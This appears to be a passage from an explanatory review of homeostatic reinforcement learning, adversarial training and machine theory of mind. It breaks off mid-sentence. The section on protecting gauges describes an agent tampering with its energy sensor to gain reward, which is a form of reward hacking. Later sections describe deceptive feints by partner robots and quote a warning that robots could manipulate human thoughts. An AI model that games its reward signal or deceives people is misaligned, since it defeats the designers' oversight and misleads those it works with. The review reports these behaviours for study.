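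Adversarial training uses this fact. Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots in 2017 alongside a second learner that pushed them, and that gained whenever the robot did badly. The robot's policy π and the adversary's policy ν have opposite aims:

max over π, min over ν, of the expected sum of γᵗ*r*ₜ

The robot learns to succeed against the worst pushes the adversary can find, in the hope that it will then also cope with ordinary bumps and slippery floors.

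*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on teams of agents that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. The researchers disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the physics of the environment, either at random or with a learned adversary. Agents that withstood disturbed actions often failed when their observations became noisy, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to every member could fail when a single member was disturbed more strongly.

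Li and colleagues also separate two abilities that matter to an agent's integrity. Robustness is how well a policy performs during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers from the state the disturbance leaves it in. A policy can have one without the other. For example, a robot might walk steadily in a strong wind but be unable to get up after a fall, because it never fell in training. The best combination of training settings raised robustness by about 35% and resilience by 60% on average. Sharing one set of parameters among all the agents, a common practice, could reduce robustness.

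An opponent can also defeat an agent without being good at the game. Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that wrestled or tried to run past each other. They froze one robot's policy and trained an adversary against it. The adversary often won without touching the other robot, by lying on the ground in strange positions that made it stumble. The losing robots had trained only against competent opponents, which didn't behave this way.

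Even very strong agents have such weaknesses. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games, although amateurs could beat the adversary itself. Later, training Go programs against known attacks stopped those attacks, but newly trained adversaries could still beat the programs. Surviving every opponent in training therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will survive a new one.

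Opponents can also provide a curriculum, a series of problems that get harder as the agent improves, because each side's new strategy gives the other a new problem to solve. The best-known example is a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. Hiders scored when they stayed out of sight, and seekers scored when they saw a hider. Neither team scored for using the boxes and ramps in the arena. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Later, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and move it across the floor, which the designers had not expected the simulator to allow.

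The contest gave the agents skills, but they had no bodies to look after. When the seekers found a hider, it lost points but suffered no damage. To serve as the first stage of the proposal, such a contest would need to affect the agents' ability to keep acting.

An opponent that is too strong also teaches nothing, since the agent loses whatever it does. Dennis and colleagues (2020) addressed this with an adversary that builds environments instead of fighting in them. Its reward is the difference between two learners' scores in the same environment, so it gets nothing for an impossible maze, where both score zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers among copies of themselves over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. The drivers learned to handle merges and junctions without examples of human driving. This is an impressive result for self-play, but driving among copies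 that follow the same policy is a narrower test than driving among others that try to cause a crash.

### Choosing variables and protecting the gauges

Evolution hasn't given a robot its set points, so the designer has to choose them, and the obvious choices can be wrong. A squared drive treats deviations in either direction as equally bad, which makes sense for body temperature but not for a motor, where any temperature below the limit may be fine. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes robots in which a drive has no effect on behaviour until it reaches an activation level, which avoids this problem.

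Small changes in these choices can have large effects. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated foragers stocked up on one resource before looking for others, and that their behaviour could switch abruptly when a set point changed. If a robot's drive covers charge and temperature but omits the wear on its joints, the robot may learn a fast gait that ruins them.

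Even with good variables, the agent computes its drive from a reading of its energy, and that reading can be wrong. If the agent can alter the gauge, it can get reward more easily than by eating. In the worked example, an agent at −0.30 that sets its gauge to 0 gets a reward of 9 in one step, almost twice what it would get by eating. While it holds the gauge there, its measured drive stays at zero, so it loses no further reward as its real energy runs out and it dies.

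Animals have a milder version of this problem. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the value of food from taste and smell, before digestion can confirm it. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount put straight into the stomach, and why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories. Reviewers at eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that people overeat and take drugs, neither of which keeps the body stable. To account for such cases, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for very tasty food that does not depend on need. Simulated agents with this bonus settled above their set point.

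A designer can put the gauge out of the agent's reach or check it against other evidence, such as how fast the motors turn. A penalty for dying would also help, as long as the program detects death from the real energy level and not from the gauge. None of these measures is certain to work, because an agent that learns flexible behaviour may tamper with the gauge in a way the designer did not consider.

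### Resets and the move to real robots

When the simulated four-legged animal died, the program started a new episode with the animal's nutrients near their set points and its policy intact. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a death like this is not a true terminal state, because something outside the agent restores it.

How much this matters depends on how the learning algorithm treats death. If it stops counting reward at death, as is usual, the agent gains no reward from the restart. But the homeostatic formula makes death no worse than living forever with the same drive, so the agent has less reason to avoid dying than one might expect. If the algorithm mistakenly counts the restart as an ordinary step, an agent that dies at −0.9 and reappears at 0 receives a reward of 81, and it may learn to starve on purpose.

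A robot with only one life would have to learn which states are fatal without visiting them. Simulations by Keramati and Gutkin suggest this may be possible. Their agents started 30 units from the set point, knew nothing, and could move one unit up or down at a time. Each time an agent repeated a bad move, it became less likely to make that move again, so agents drifted back towards the set point. Out of 100,000 agents over 1,500 trials, none went further than 61 units from it. However, each bad move made things only slightly worse, so the agents always had warning. A robot approaching the edge of a ditch gets no such warning. If it has never fallen, it needs some other source of caution, such as a model of the world or training in simulation.

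Simulation is also a practical necessity. The four-legged animal learned from up to 150 million steps, which would take a single physical robot about 87 days of continuous walking, with many falls early in training. Friction, sensor delays and battery wear on a real robot may differ from those in the simulator, so engineers often vary these properties at random during training to keep the policy from depending on exact values.

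On a real machine, saving energy can also conflict with staying intact. According to *AI-driven quadruped robots*, a review of walking robots, setting penalties for energy use too high can slow the gait or make it less robust. A robot that saves charge by barely lifting its feet may trip more often. Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic reinforcement learning has worked on physical systems, but they cite only one study, a 2024 preprint on integrated robot behaviour. Most of the evidence that agents can learn to keep themselves intact still comes from simulated bodies.

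## How can an agent infer hidden states from behaviour?

In the second stage of the proposal, the learner estimates a partner's internal state from what the partner does. It could assume that the partner acts sensibly and infer which goals and beliefs would have led to the observed actions. Alternatively, a designer could train a neural network to find regularities in the behaviour of many agents. Neither method requires the learner to have needs of its own, unlike methods that reuse the learner's own decision-making as the model.

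### Working backwards from actions to goals

Planning starts from a goal and finds cheap ways to reach it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works back to the goal. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this idea to explain how people guess where someone is going. Their observer compares possible goals with Bayes' rule:

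P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is the probability of a goal before the partner moves. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability that a partner with that goal would have acted as this one did. The observer multiplies the two for each goal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assume that the partner usually takes the best action but sometimes doesn't:

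P(action | goal) ∝ exp(*c* · *Q*)

Here *Q* is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the partner starts with that action, and *c* measures how reliably the partner picks the best action. At *c* = 0, the partner picks actions at random.

Suppose the second robot in the yard can move one square north, south, east or west, with a reward of −1 per move. Charger A is two squares east and two squares north of it, and charger B is two squares east and two squares south. The observer gives each charger a probability of 0.5 and sets *c* to 1. If the robot wants charger A, a step north or east leaves it three squares away, so *Q* is −4. A step south or west leaves it five squares away, so *Q* is −6. North and east therefore have a probability of 0.44 each, and south and west 0.06 each. The robot then goes east once and north twice.

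| Step | Probability of the step if the goal is A | Probability of the step if the goal is B | Probability of A after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The step east doesn't change the observer's probabilities, because it is on a shortest path to both chargers. The first step north raises the probability of A, and raises it more when *c* is higher. With *c* = 0.5 the probability would rise only to 0.73, since a careless robot might go north by mistake, and with *c* = 2 it would rise to 0.98. The observer can also predict the next move by averaging over the two goals. After the third step, it assigns a probability of about 0.71 to a step east, onto charger A.

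If the robot had gone south after its first step north, the two moves would have cancelled out and the probability of A would have returned to 0.50. If the observer instead assumes a 25% chance that the robot switches its target charger between steps, older moves count for less, and the same step south lowers the probability of A to 0.23.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with people's judgments. They showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. The version that allowed the goal to change correlated with the volunteers' answers at 0.97, and the version with a single fixed goal at 0.82. When other volunteers saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.57.

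A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. It failed when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. In some mazes, for example, the shortest way to one goal was through a gap in a wall. When the dot went around the wall instead, people concluded that it probably wasn't heading for that goal. The full model's output matched their judgement because it calculated what the dot would have done if that had been its goal. All these correlations measure agreement with people's guesses, which can be wrong.

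### Adding beliefs

The maze model assumes that the partner knows where everything is. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hungry student and three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. The campus has two parking spots, and from his office the student can see only the nearer one, where the Korean truck is parked. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

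Sixteen people who watched an animation of this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. That truck appears nowhere in the scene, so an observer that considered only the objects present could not have reached this answer. The model does so by adding terms for what the student sees and believes:

P(*B*, *D*, *V*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × P(*B*₁ | *V*, *B*₀) × P(*V* | *S*) × P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

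Read from right to left, the formula describes one decision by the student. He starts with beliefs *B*₀ and desires *D* in a situation *S*. His view *V* from where he stands changes his beliefs to *B*₁. He then takes the action *A* that best serves his desires given those beliefs, again with occasional mistakes. The *B* on the left stands for both *B*₀ and *B*₁. The full model repeats this calculation at every step.

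The same formula covers the earlier case of the two closed boxes, where the observer could infer which fruit the partner wanted because it knew what the partner had seen.

Baker and colleagues compared the model with a version in which the student always knew which trucks were where, so it could not represent his mistake. The full model closely matched people's judgements in two experiments, but it only had to cover a few possible trucks and parking spots. In a larger setting, someone has to decide which beliefs and desires the model should include.

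### Recovering a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formulated in 2000, estimates a whole reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. An observer using it might infer that the partner gains 10 points for reaching a charger and loses 3 for each muddy square. The observer could then predict what the partner would do in a new yard, where the old paths don't exist.

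Inference is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for every outcome is consistent with anything the partner does, because it makes all actions equally good. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Keramati and Gutkin's proof also implies that an agent rewarded whenever its drive falls behaves exactly like one that receives a small penalty on every step in proportion to its drive, as long as neither can die.

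Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the possible rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere. It matters when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the situations the observer has seen but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a partner that eats red food in a field with only red food may prefer red or may eat anything. To find out which, the observer has to see it in a field that also has other food, or rely on prior assumptions about what agents usually like.

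Allowing for mistakes also makes it harder to infer what a partner wants, because *c* multiplies *Q* in the likelihood formula and only their product affects behaviour. A careful partner that mildly wants to recharge can act the same way as a careless one that strongly wants to. Reversing the signs of both *c* and *Q* leaves the product unchanged, so the same actions fit equally well with a partner that hates chargers and reliably picks the worst option.

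This ambiguity affects the third stage of the proposal. An agent that acts to reduce *D*₁ + *w* · *D*₂ must estimate *D*₂, the partner's drive, on the same scale as its own. It can infer from behaviour that the partner prefers charging to resting, but not how large the partner's need is compared with its own. A designer has to supply that comparison, for example by assuming that both robots have similar bodies and are equally careful.

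### Partners that model each other

The student with the food trucks ignores whoever is watching him. Two robots that want the same charger may each wait to see what the other does, and then each has to consider what the other expects.

The standard model of a single agent that cannot observe the full state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities with every observation. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to its partner's possible beliefs, goals and ways of choosing actions. But if the partner models the agent in the same way, the partner's beliefs include beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and so on without end.

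Interactive POMDPs stop this regress by assigning each agent a finite level. A level-0 agent treats other agents as part of the environment. A level-1 agent models its partner as level-0, and a level-2 agent models its partner as level-1. Baker and colleagues place their food-truck observer at level 1, which is enough for a student who isn't thinking about the observer.

Each level of reasoning multiplies the number of planning problems an observer has to solve. An observer that considers 100 combinations of belief and goal has to solve 100 problems at level 1, one for each partner it might be facing. At level 2, each of those possible partners has 100 possible models of the observer, which makes 10,000 problems, and at level 3 there are a million. The full problem is larger still, because a belief is a set of probabilities that can take infinitely many values and changes with every observation.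 A program can reduce the computation by considering only a sample of the possible models and stopping after one or two levels, but it will then misinterpret a partner that reasons at a higher level than it does.

### The theory-of-mind network of 2018

All these methods need a person to write down how agents make decisions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn this instead. They wanted ToMnet to predict what a new agent would do next after observing it briefly. This is a form of meta-learning because training improves the network's ability to learn about new agents.

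ToMnet has three parts:

- The character network reads records of the agent's past episodes. It turns each one into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to form a summary of what this agent is generally like.
- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with the character summary. It produces a second summary, which can reflect things that change from moment to moment, such as what the agent has seen.
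- The prediction network takes both summaries and the current state of the world. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, for the objects it will eventually pick up, and for the squares where it will spend its time.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all the parts together on the errors in these predictions. Nobody told the network what the summaries should contain.

The agents moved through small grid worlds with walls and four coloured objects. The main experiment used three kinds of agent. Blind agents could observe only their own last action and reward, a second kind saw a five-by-five window of squares but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. For each kind, the researchers trained ten agents to prefer each of the four objects, for a total of 120, and then trained another 120 in the same way for testing. ToMnet inferred from past episodes which kind of agent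 it was observing. It predicted that blind agents would go straight until they hit a wall, and that agents with sight and memory would explore. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

In the false-belief test, the agent had to reach a marked square before collecting its favourite object. When it got there, the four objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent could see the swap, it usually changed course. If the swap happened out of its sight, it headed back to where the object had been, as Sally goes back to the basket. ToMnet saw every swap, but it predicted that an agent that had missed one would act on outdated information. It made similar predictions even when its training had contained no swaps.

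The observer network did not learn exactly where each agent's sight ended, and it overestimated how much agents would react to distant swaps. An observer could get much the same result without representing any beliefs, by using the rule that nearby changes affect an agent more than distant ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues think an observer can learn that agents have their own picture of the world simply by watching competent agents that see only part of it, and they do not credit the network's design with any special ability.

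Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to predict an agent's beliefs. They first trained the agents to report their beliefs about each object's location, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They point out that such reports are much scarcer for people.

ToMnet is now mainly of historical interest. It observed single agents in grid worlds, with a full view from above, and never had to act on its predictions. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes later work that adapted the Sally-Anne test into written stories and pictures. It also notes that learned models have the advantage that they can capture irrational habits, which a model of a rational planner leaves out. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) lists nine benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Much of the recent work tests language models, while other researchers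 have applied the idea of a learned observer to robots.

### A robot observer and a blocked view

In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) at Columbia University gave a neural network, acting as the observer, only images from a camera above a small arena. In the arena, a wheeled robot moved towards green circles that stood for food. From one image of 64 by 64 pixels, the network produced another that showed the path the robot would take and removed any food it would eat. The researchers did not label the green circles as food or the robot as an agent.

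The researchers programmed the robot with four behaviours, such as driving straight to the food or zigzagging towards it. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted path came within one robot's width of the right food. The observer predicted correctly in 98.5% of cases, without being told which behaviour the robot was using. This figure excludes the 6.65% of cases that the software could not score.

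In a further experiment, the robot drove to the nearest food it could see, but a red box sometimes hid the closest piece from the robot. The observer's camera captured the whole scene, so the observer had to account for the robot's different view.

| Training examples | Correct when the nearest food was visible to the robot | Correct when a box hid the nearest food |
|---|---|---|
| Only cases with the food visible | 97.3% | 56.8% |
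| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

After the mixed training, moving the box so that it no longer hid the nearest food also changed the prediction, as it should. But the observer depended on colour. It did worse when the researchers shifted the colours of the food and the box 40% of the way towards each other, and it failed when the shift was 60%.

Chen and colleagues call this a false-belief test, but the robot merely doesn't know about the hidden food. It has no reason to think that the food is somewhere else. The design also doesn't separate what the robot can see from what it can reach. The robot always drove in a straight line, so any box that hid the food also blocked its path. An observer could have learned that robots don't drive through boxes, without learning anything about what the robot could see. A low box that the robot could see over but not drive through would separate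 the two explanations. Chen and colleagues accept that no such test can prove that an observer models the other agent.

Their observer also had a better view than a robot on the ground would have. *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (2021), published a few months later, applied a similar method to robots that play hide-and-seek. To play well, a robot has to work out what its opponent can see and where its opponent will go.

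### Training partners as the curriculum

Training on mixed examples raised the Columbia observer's score on hidden food from 57% to 100% without any change to the network. What such an observer can learn depends on the partners and situations it is trained on. It can learn to infer a hidden state only if that state varies among its training partners and affects their behaviour.

An observer can also learn from a population what to expect of a new agent before seeing much of its behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed this with agents that chose at random among five actions, each agent with its own fixed probabilities. Most agents in one population nearly always repeated a favourite action, while those in another were much more erratic. After seeing a new agent move left once, an ideal observer would put the probability of another move left at 96% in the first population, but only 25%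 in the second. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal observer's for agents like those it had trained on, and worse for agents from the other population. When it trained on both, it learned to infer which population an agent came from.

Diverse partners can also change how the learner itself behaves. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google studied this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). In each of 100 rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

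The hidden state here is the partner's strategy, a disposition. Against a partner that ignores the learner's moves, defecting always earns 1 point more per round than cooperating. Against a partner that copies the learner's last move, steady cooperation earns 100 points over the game, whereas steady defection earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A learner that doesn't know which partner it has must find out from the early rounds.

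Learning agents played half their games with each other and half with simple partners. Each simple partner had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners weren't told which partner they had. Their policies were small recurrent networks, which carry information from one round to the next, so the learners could adapt within a game without changing their parameters. Weis and colleagues call this in-context inference.

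Under these conditions the learners came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and with a new one that predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted outcomes. Each result covers ten runs from different random starting points. In two further experiments the learners ended up defecting. One removed the simple partners, and the other gave each learner its partner's identity at the start, along with the five probabilities if that partner was a simple one.

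Weis and colleagues explain in three steps why giving the learners the answer made cooperation disappear, and they trained agents separately to check each step.

1. A learner that meets many unknown partners has to adapt during the game to whatever its partner seems to be doing.
2. This makes it open to extortion. Another learner can play so that cooperating is the first learner's best reply, and still defect often enough to take more than its share. With the standard algorithm, agents trained against a frozen adaptive player averaged about 1.25 points, more than the 1 point that mutual cooperation pays.
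3. When two extortionate agents meet, each makes cooperation pay for the other, so both move towards cooperation.

A learner that already knows its partner's strategy does not need to adapt during the game, so its partner has nothing to exploit and no way to push it towards cooperation.

The third step was less reliable with the standard algorithm, whose agents first moved towards cooperation but in some runs went back to defecting. The study also covers only one game with two actions, and its agents cooperate because doing so increases their reward. Still, it shows that the mix of partners, and whether the learner has to identify them, can determine which behaviour emerges.

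A curriculum along these lines for the robots in the yard would vary the partners' battery levels, range of sight and preferred chargers without labelling them for the learner. It would also include situations in which different hidden states lead to different actions. The learner would learn very little from a partner that always has a low battery and is always near a charger.

### Unfamiliar partners

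ToMnet's 120 test agents were new individuals, but they came from the same training procedure as the first 120 and had the same four preferences, so success with them doesn't show that the network could handle a new kind of agent.

Inverse planning has a similar weakness, because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list. Suppose the robot in the worked example wants neither charger and is heading for a patch of shade in the north. After its two steps north, the observer still gives charger A a probability of 0.98.

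One remedy is to add a third possibility, "something else", under which the robot is equally likely to go in any direction. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the probability of charger A after the same steps is 0.83. If the robot then goes two squares further north instead of turning to the charger, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.66. The observer still doesn't know about the shade, but it has noticed that its list is incomplete and could look for more evidence before it acts.

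### Partners that learn or deceive

When a partner learns, old observations of it become misleading. The simplest response is to give recent behaviour more weight, as the model with changing goals does. This helps when the partner changes slowly, but the observer's estimate will always lag a little behind the partner's current state.

A more ambitious response is to predict how the partner learns. According to Weis and colleagues, earlier methods did this in two ways. Some calculated how the partner would update its policy, assuming that its learning rule was known. Others treated many of the partner's updates as a single long game, which required the partner to learn quickly and the observer to learn slowly. The mixed population makes both assumptions unnecessary, at least in the prisoner's dilemma.

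A deceptive partner can exploit the observer's assumption that it is acting efficiently. In the worked example, a robot that wants charger B can go east and then north, which leads the observer to give charger A a probability of 0.88. The robot can then turn round and reach B, taking only two more steps in total than the direct route. The detour is worthwhile if a rival robot has meanwhile left to guard charger A.

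To detect such a feint, the observer needs at least a level-2 model, in which the partner considers what the observer will conclude. Using this model also makes the observer less certain about honest partners, because if feints are common, a step north is weak evidence for either charger.

Better prediction could also help the observer deceive. In Columbia Engineering's account of the robot study, Lipson warned that robots able to anticipate how people think might learn to manipulate those thoughts.

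### States that leave no trace

Some internal states don't affect behaviour in the situations an observer sees. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiments, blind agents had favourite objects, like the other agents, but couldn't see where the objects were, so they couldn't head for them. ToMnet's summaries of the blind agents contained nothing about their preferences and defaulted to what was typical of the population. This is the right response to a lack of evidence, provided that whatever uses the summary treats it as a guess. For example, a robot would be wrong to conclude from its partner's silence that the partner was fine.

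The same problem arises with need and distress. A robot with a dead motor can't go to a charger however low its battery is, and a person may hide pain or be unable to show it. More of the same observations won't reveal these states, but the observer can change the situation, for example by bringing the charger closer, or it can ask.

An agent can also infer hidden states from the traces that behaviour leaves behind. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, point out that people do this, as when a chewed pencil suggests that its owner was anxious. Their model uses such traces when the observer did not see the behaviour itself. This only works if the state caused some behaviour, so it cannot reveal a need that had no effect on what the partner did. Detecting such a need would require a sensor that measures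 the state directly, or a reason to think that the partner is in the same state the observer would be in if it were in the partner's place.

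## Can an agent use itself as the model of another?

An agent that has learned to act already has a working model of one agent, itself. In self-simulation, it applies that model to a partner, much as people do according to simulation theory. Some systems reuse an agent's policy, value function or world model this way.

Self-simulation needs less data than learning about partners from scratch. ToMnet learned how agents behave by observing 120 of them, whereas a robot that can already reach a charger can roughly predict how a robot with a low battery moves around the yard. Self-simulation also leaves fewer explanations to consider, because only some of the countless rewards that fit a given route would make the observer itself take it.

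Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should start by simulating it with the machine's own thinking process, then keep updating its model from experience. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, explain that the self is a convenient prior because, if the partner works the same way as the agent, the agent's model of itself is also its model of the partner. However, it is difficult to know how alike the two are.

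### Searching for the partner's goal

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues introduced Self Other-Modeling (SOM) in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They tested it on games in which two players can see the whole grid but cannot see each other's goals or communicate.

Each player has a neural network with three inputs: the grid with the player's own position marked, the player's own goal, and its estimate of the other player's goal. The network outputs a probability for each action, which the player uses to choose its move. To interpret the other player's move, it runs the same network with the inputs swapped, so that the other player's position and estimated goal take the place of its own.

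At the start of a game, the player gives every possible goal the same weight. After the partner takes an action *a*, the player calculates how likely its own policy would have been to take that action in the partner's position. It then adjusts the estimated goal *z* to reduce

−log π(*a* | partner's position, *z*, own goal)

which is small when the policy gives the action a high probability. In most experiments the player made ten such adjustments after each move, without changing the network's parameters. Those changed only at the end of the game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

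For example, when the second robot in the yard steps north, this search shifts the estimate towards charger A. Inverse planning did the same, but it needed a hand-written model of how the partner plans.

The swap mistakenly puts the observer's real goal where the partner's guess about that goal should be, so the simulated partner has information that the real partner has to work out. Simulation theorists attribute young children's errors in the Sally-Anne test to a similar mistake.

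Raileanu and colleagues used three games:

- In the coin game, each player had a colour, and both earned more if they collected coins in either player's colour and avoided a third. SOM players collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the useless one. Players without a model of the partner's goal collected the two about equally. Some of these could predict the partner's next move about half the time, but did not learn to use this to choose coins.
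- In the recipe game, two players competed for ingredients, and only one could finish its recipe. SOM players won about 75–80% of games against players without an explicit estimate of the opponent's goal. They lost by a wide margin to players that were told the goal.
- In the door game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to its goal. SOM had a smaller advantage here.

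Across the games, SOM players identified the partner's goal in about 60–80% of episodes, counting only estimates that stayed correct until the end. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the successful identifications came within the first five steps. Players took longer to identify the goal in the door game, which left them less time to use that information.

The door game also shows that self-simulation requires an agent to have learned its partner's role. A player that had only walked to goals would have no policy for standing on switches, so it could not recognise a partner doing that. The method worked because Raileanu and colleagues drew both players from a pool of five agents and hid their identities, which meant every agent had to learn both roles.

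SOM needs no extra parameters to model a partner, but it takes longer to train than the alternatives because of the search after every move. The search also covers only goals the agent has been trained to pursue. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the other player is just like the agent itself, and they list partners with different rewards, roles or possible actions as future work.

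### Borrowing values instead of goals

An agent can also use its own action-value function to estimate a partner's values. This function, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates how much reward an agent will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), a simulated robot applied its own Q to an imagined state in which it had changed places with a cat. The robot then chose actions by a weighted average of its own value and its estimate of the cat's.

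The robot earned a point for every step it kept working, and the robot and the cat could each harm the other in a collision. A selfish robot had a reason to harm the cat, since this removed the only danger in the room. Robots that gave more weight to the cat's estimated value harmed it less often. They learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive without harming it.

This worked because being harmed was bad for both the robot and the cat. If the robot had also been rewarded for vacuuming, it would have wrongly assumed that the cat cared about clean floors. Bussmann and colleagues expect physical harm to be bad for many kinds of agent, but note that many other rewards are specific to one agent or task. They suggest using the method as a prior when an agent first meets a new kind of partner.

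*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) allows the partner to want different things from the agent modelling it. The paper gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. EMOTE learns which things to swap in this way.

Suppose the learner wants green pellets and its partner wants red ones. There is a red pellet to the partner's left and a green one below it, and the partner goes left. In the same position, the learner would go down. EMOTE explains the partner's move in four steps:

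1. An Imagination Network receives the partner's view and produces an altered version, called the empathetic state. After training, this version has a green pellet on the left.
2. A copy of the learner's own Q function evaluates the actions in the altered view. It now favours going left, as the partner did.
3. EMOTE treats these values as the partner's values in the original view.
4. It calculates the reward that would produce them.

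EMOTE trains only the Imagination Network. With *s* for the partner's view and *s*ₑ for the altered one, the network minimises

(1 − δ) · (error in predicting the partner's action) + δ · |*s* − *s*ₑ|

The first term changes the view until the learner would act as the partner did. The second keeps the changes small, so that walls still appear as walls. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. At δ = 1 the view wouldn't change at all, and the learner would attribute its own preferences to the partner.

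For the last step, EMOTE subtracts the value of what comes next from the value of the action:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the partner's next actions. If going left is worth 19 and the best action afterwards is worth 10, and γ is 0.9, then the reward for that step is 19 − 0.9 × 10 = 10.

Senadeera and colleagues added the inferred reward to the learner's own and tested whether the learner became more considerate. In two games, the learner could open a door for its partner by giving up a little of its own reward. In two others, it could earn points by harming the partner. The table compares EMOTE with an earlier method that infers the partner's reward separately and then rescales it, and with a version in which programmers wrote the exchange of colours by hand. EMOTE has two figures, one for a network that alters the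 view one feature at a time and one for a network that alters all the features at once.

| What the learner did | No model of the partner | Earlier method | EMOTE | Exchange written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a door to free the partner | 44% | 99% | 99%, 83% | 100% |
| Opened a door to one of the partner's pellets | 9% | 17% | 40%, 38% | 19% |
| Harmed a partner that also collected pellets | 50% | 45% | 24%, 17% | 10% |
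| Harmed a partner that only tried to attack | 29% | 12% | 10%, 12% | 3% |

Many of these figures have margins of 10 to 15 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. In another game with two partners, EMOTE reduced how many of the partners' pellets the learner took, but the best standard method of inverse reinforcement learning did about as well. Being considerate could also make the learner win less often. Against the partner that only attacked, EMOTE learners won 44–47% of games, compared with 73% for selfish ones.

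The altered views show how the learner interprets its partner. In the games with attacks, a button determined which agent could harm the other. The Imagination Network usually reversed the button's status, which makes sense because the partner is in danger when the learner is not. But in one of the door games, it sometimes turned the button, which the partner couldn't press, into a pellet. The button stood in front of the door the partner was trying to reach, so the partner's movements alone could not show whether it wanted the button or the door.

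Many rewards fit the same behaviour, but EMOTE always arrives at a single one, on the learner's own scale, because it assumes that for everything one agent values, the other values something to a similar degree. If all the partner's rewards and penalties were twice as large as the learner's, the partner would behave just as it would if they were equal, and EMOTE would infer that it cared half as much as it did.

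The method also fails if the partner's goals have no counterpart among the learner's own. Senadeera and colleagues give the example of a learner that collects items and a partner that explores. A partner with more varied goals than the learner would also look simpler than it is. An earlier version of *EMOTE* (2023) notes the practical limit that each partner needs its own Imagination Network.

### Telling agents from random movement

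SOM and EMOTE are given which object in the world is the partner and what it did. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried to do without this information. Their system receives only a series of observations and has to infer which movements come from an agent and what policy that agent follows. To do this, it uses a trained agent. If the system can predict a movement by adjusting the trained agent's own workings, the movement probably comes from an agent.

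The trained agent has an encoder, which estimates the state of the world from an observation. A transition model predicts how each action would change that state, a decoder turns the predicted state back into an observation, and a value network scores states. During its own training, the agent minimises

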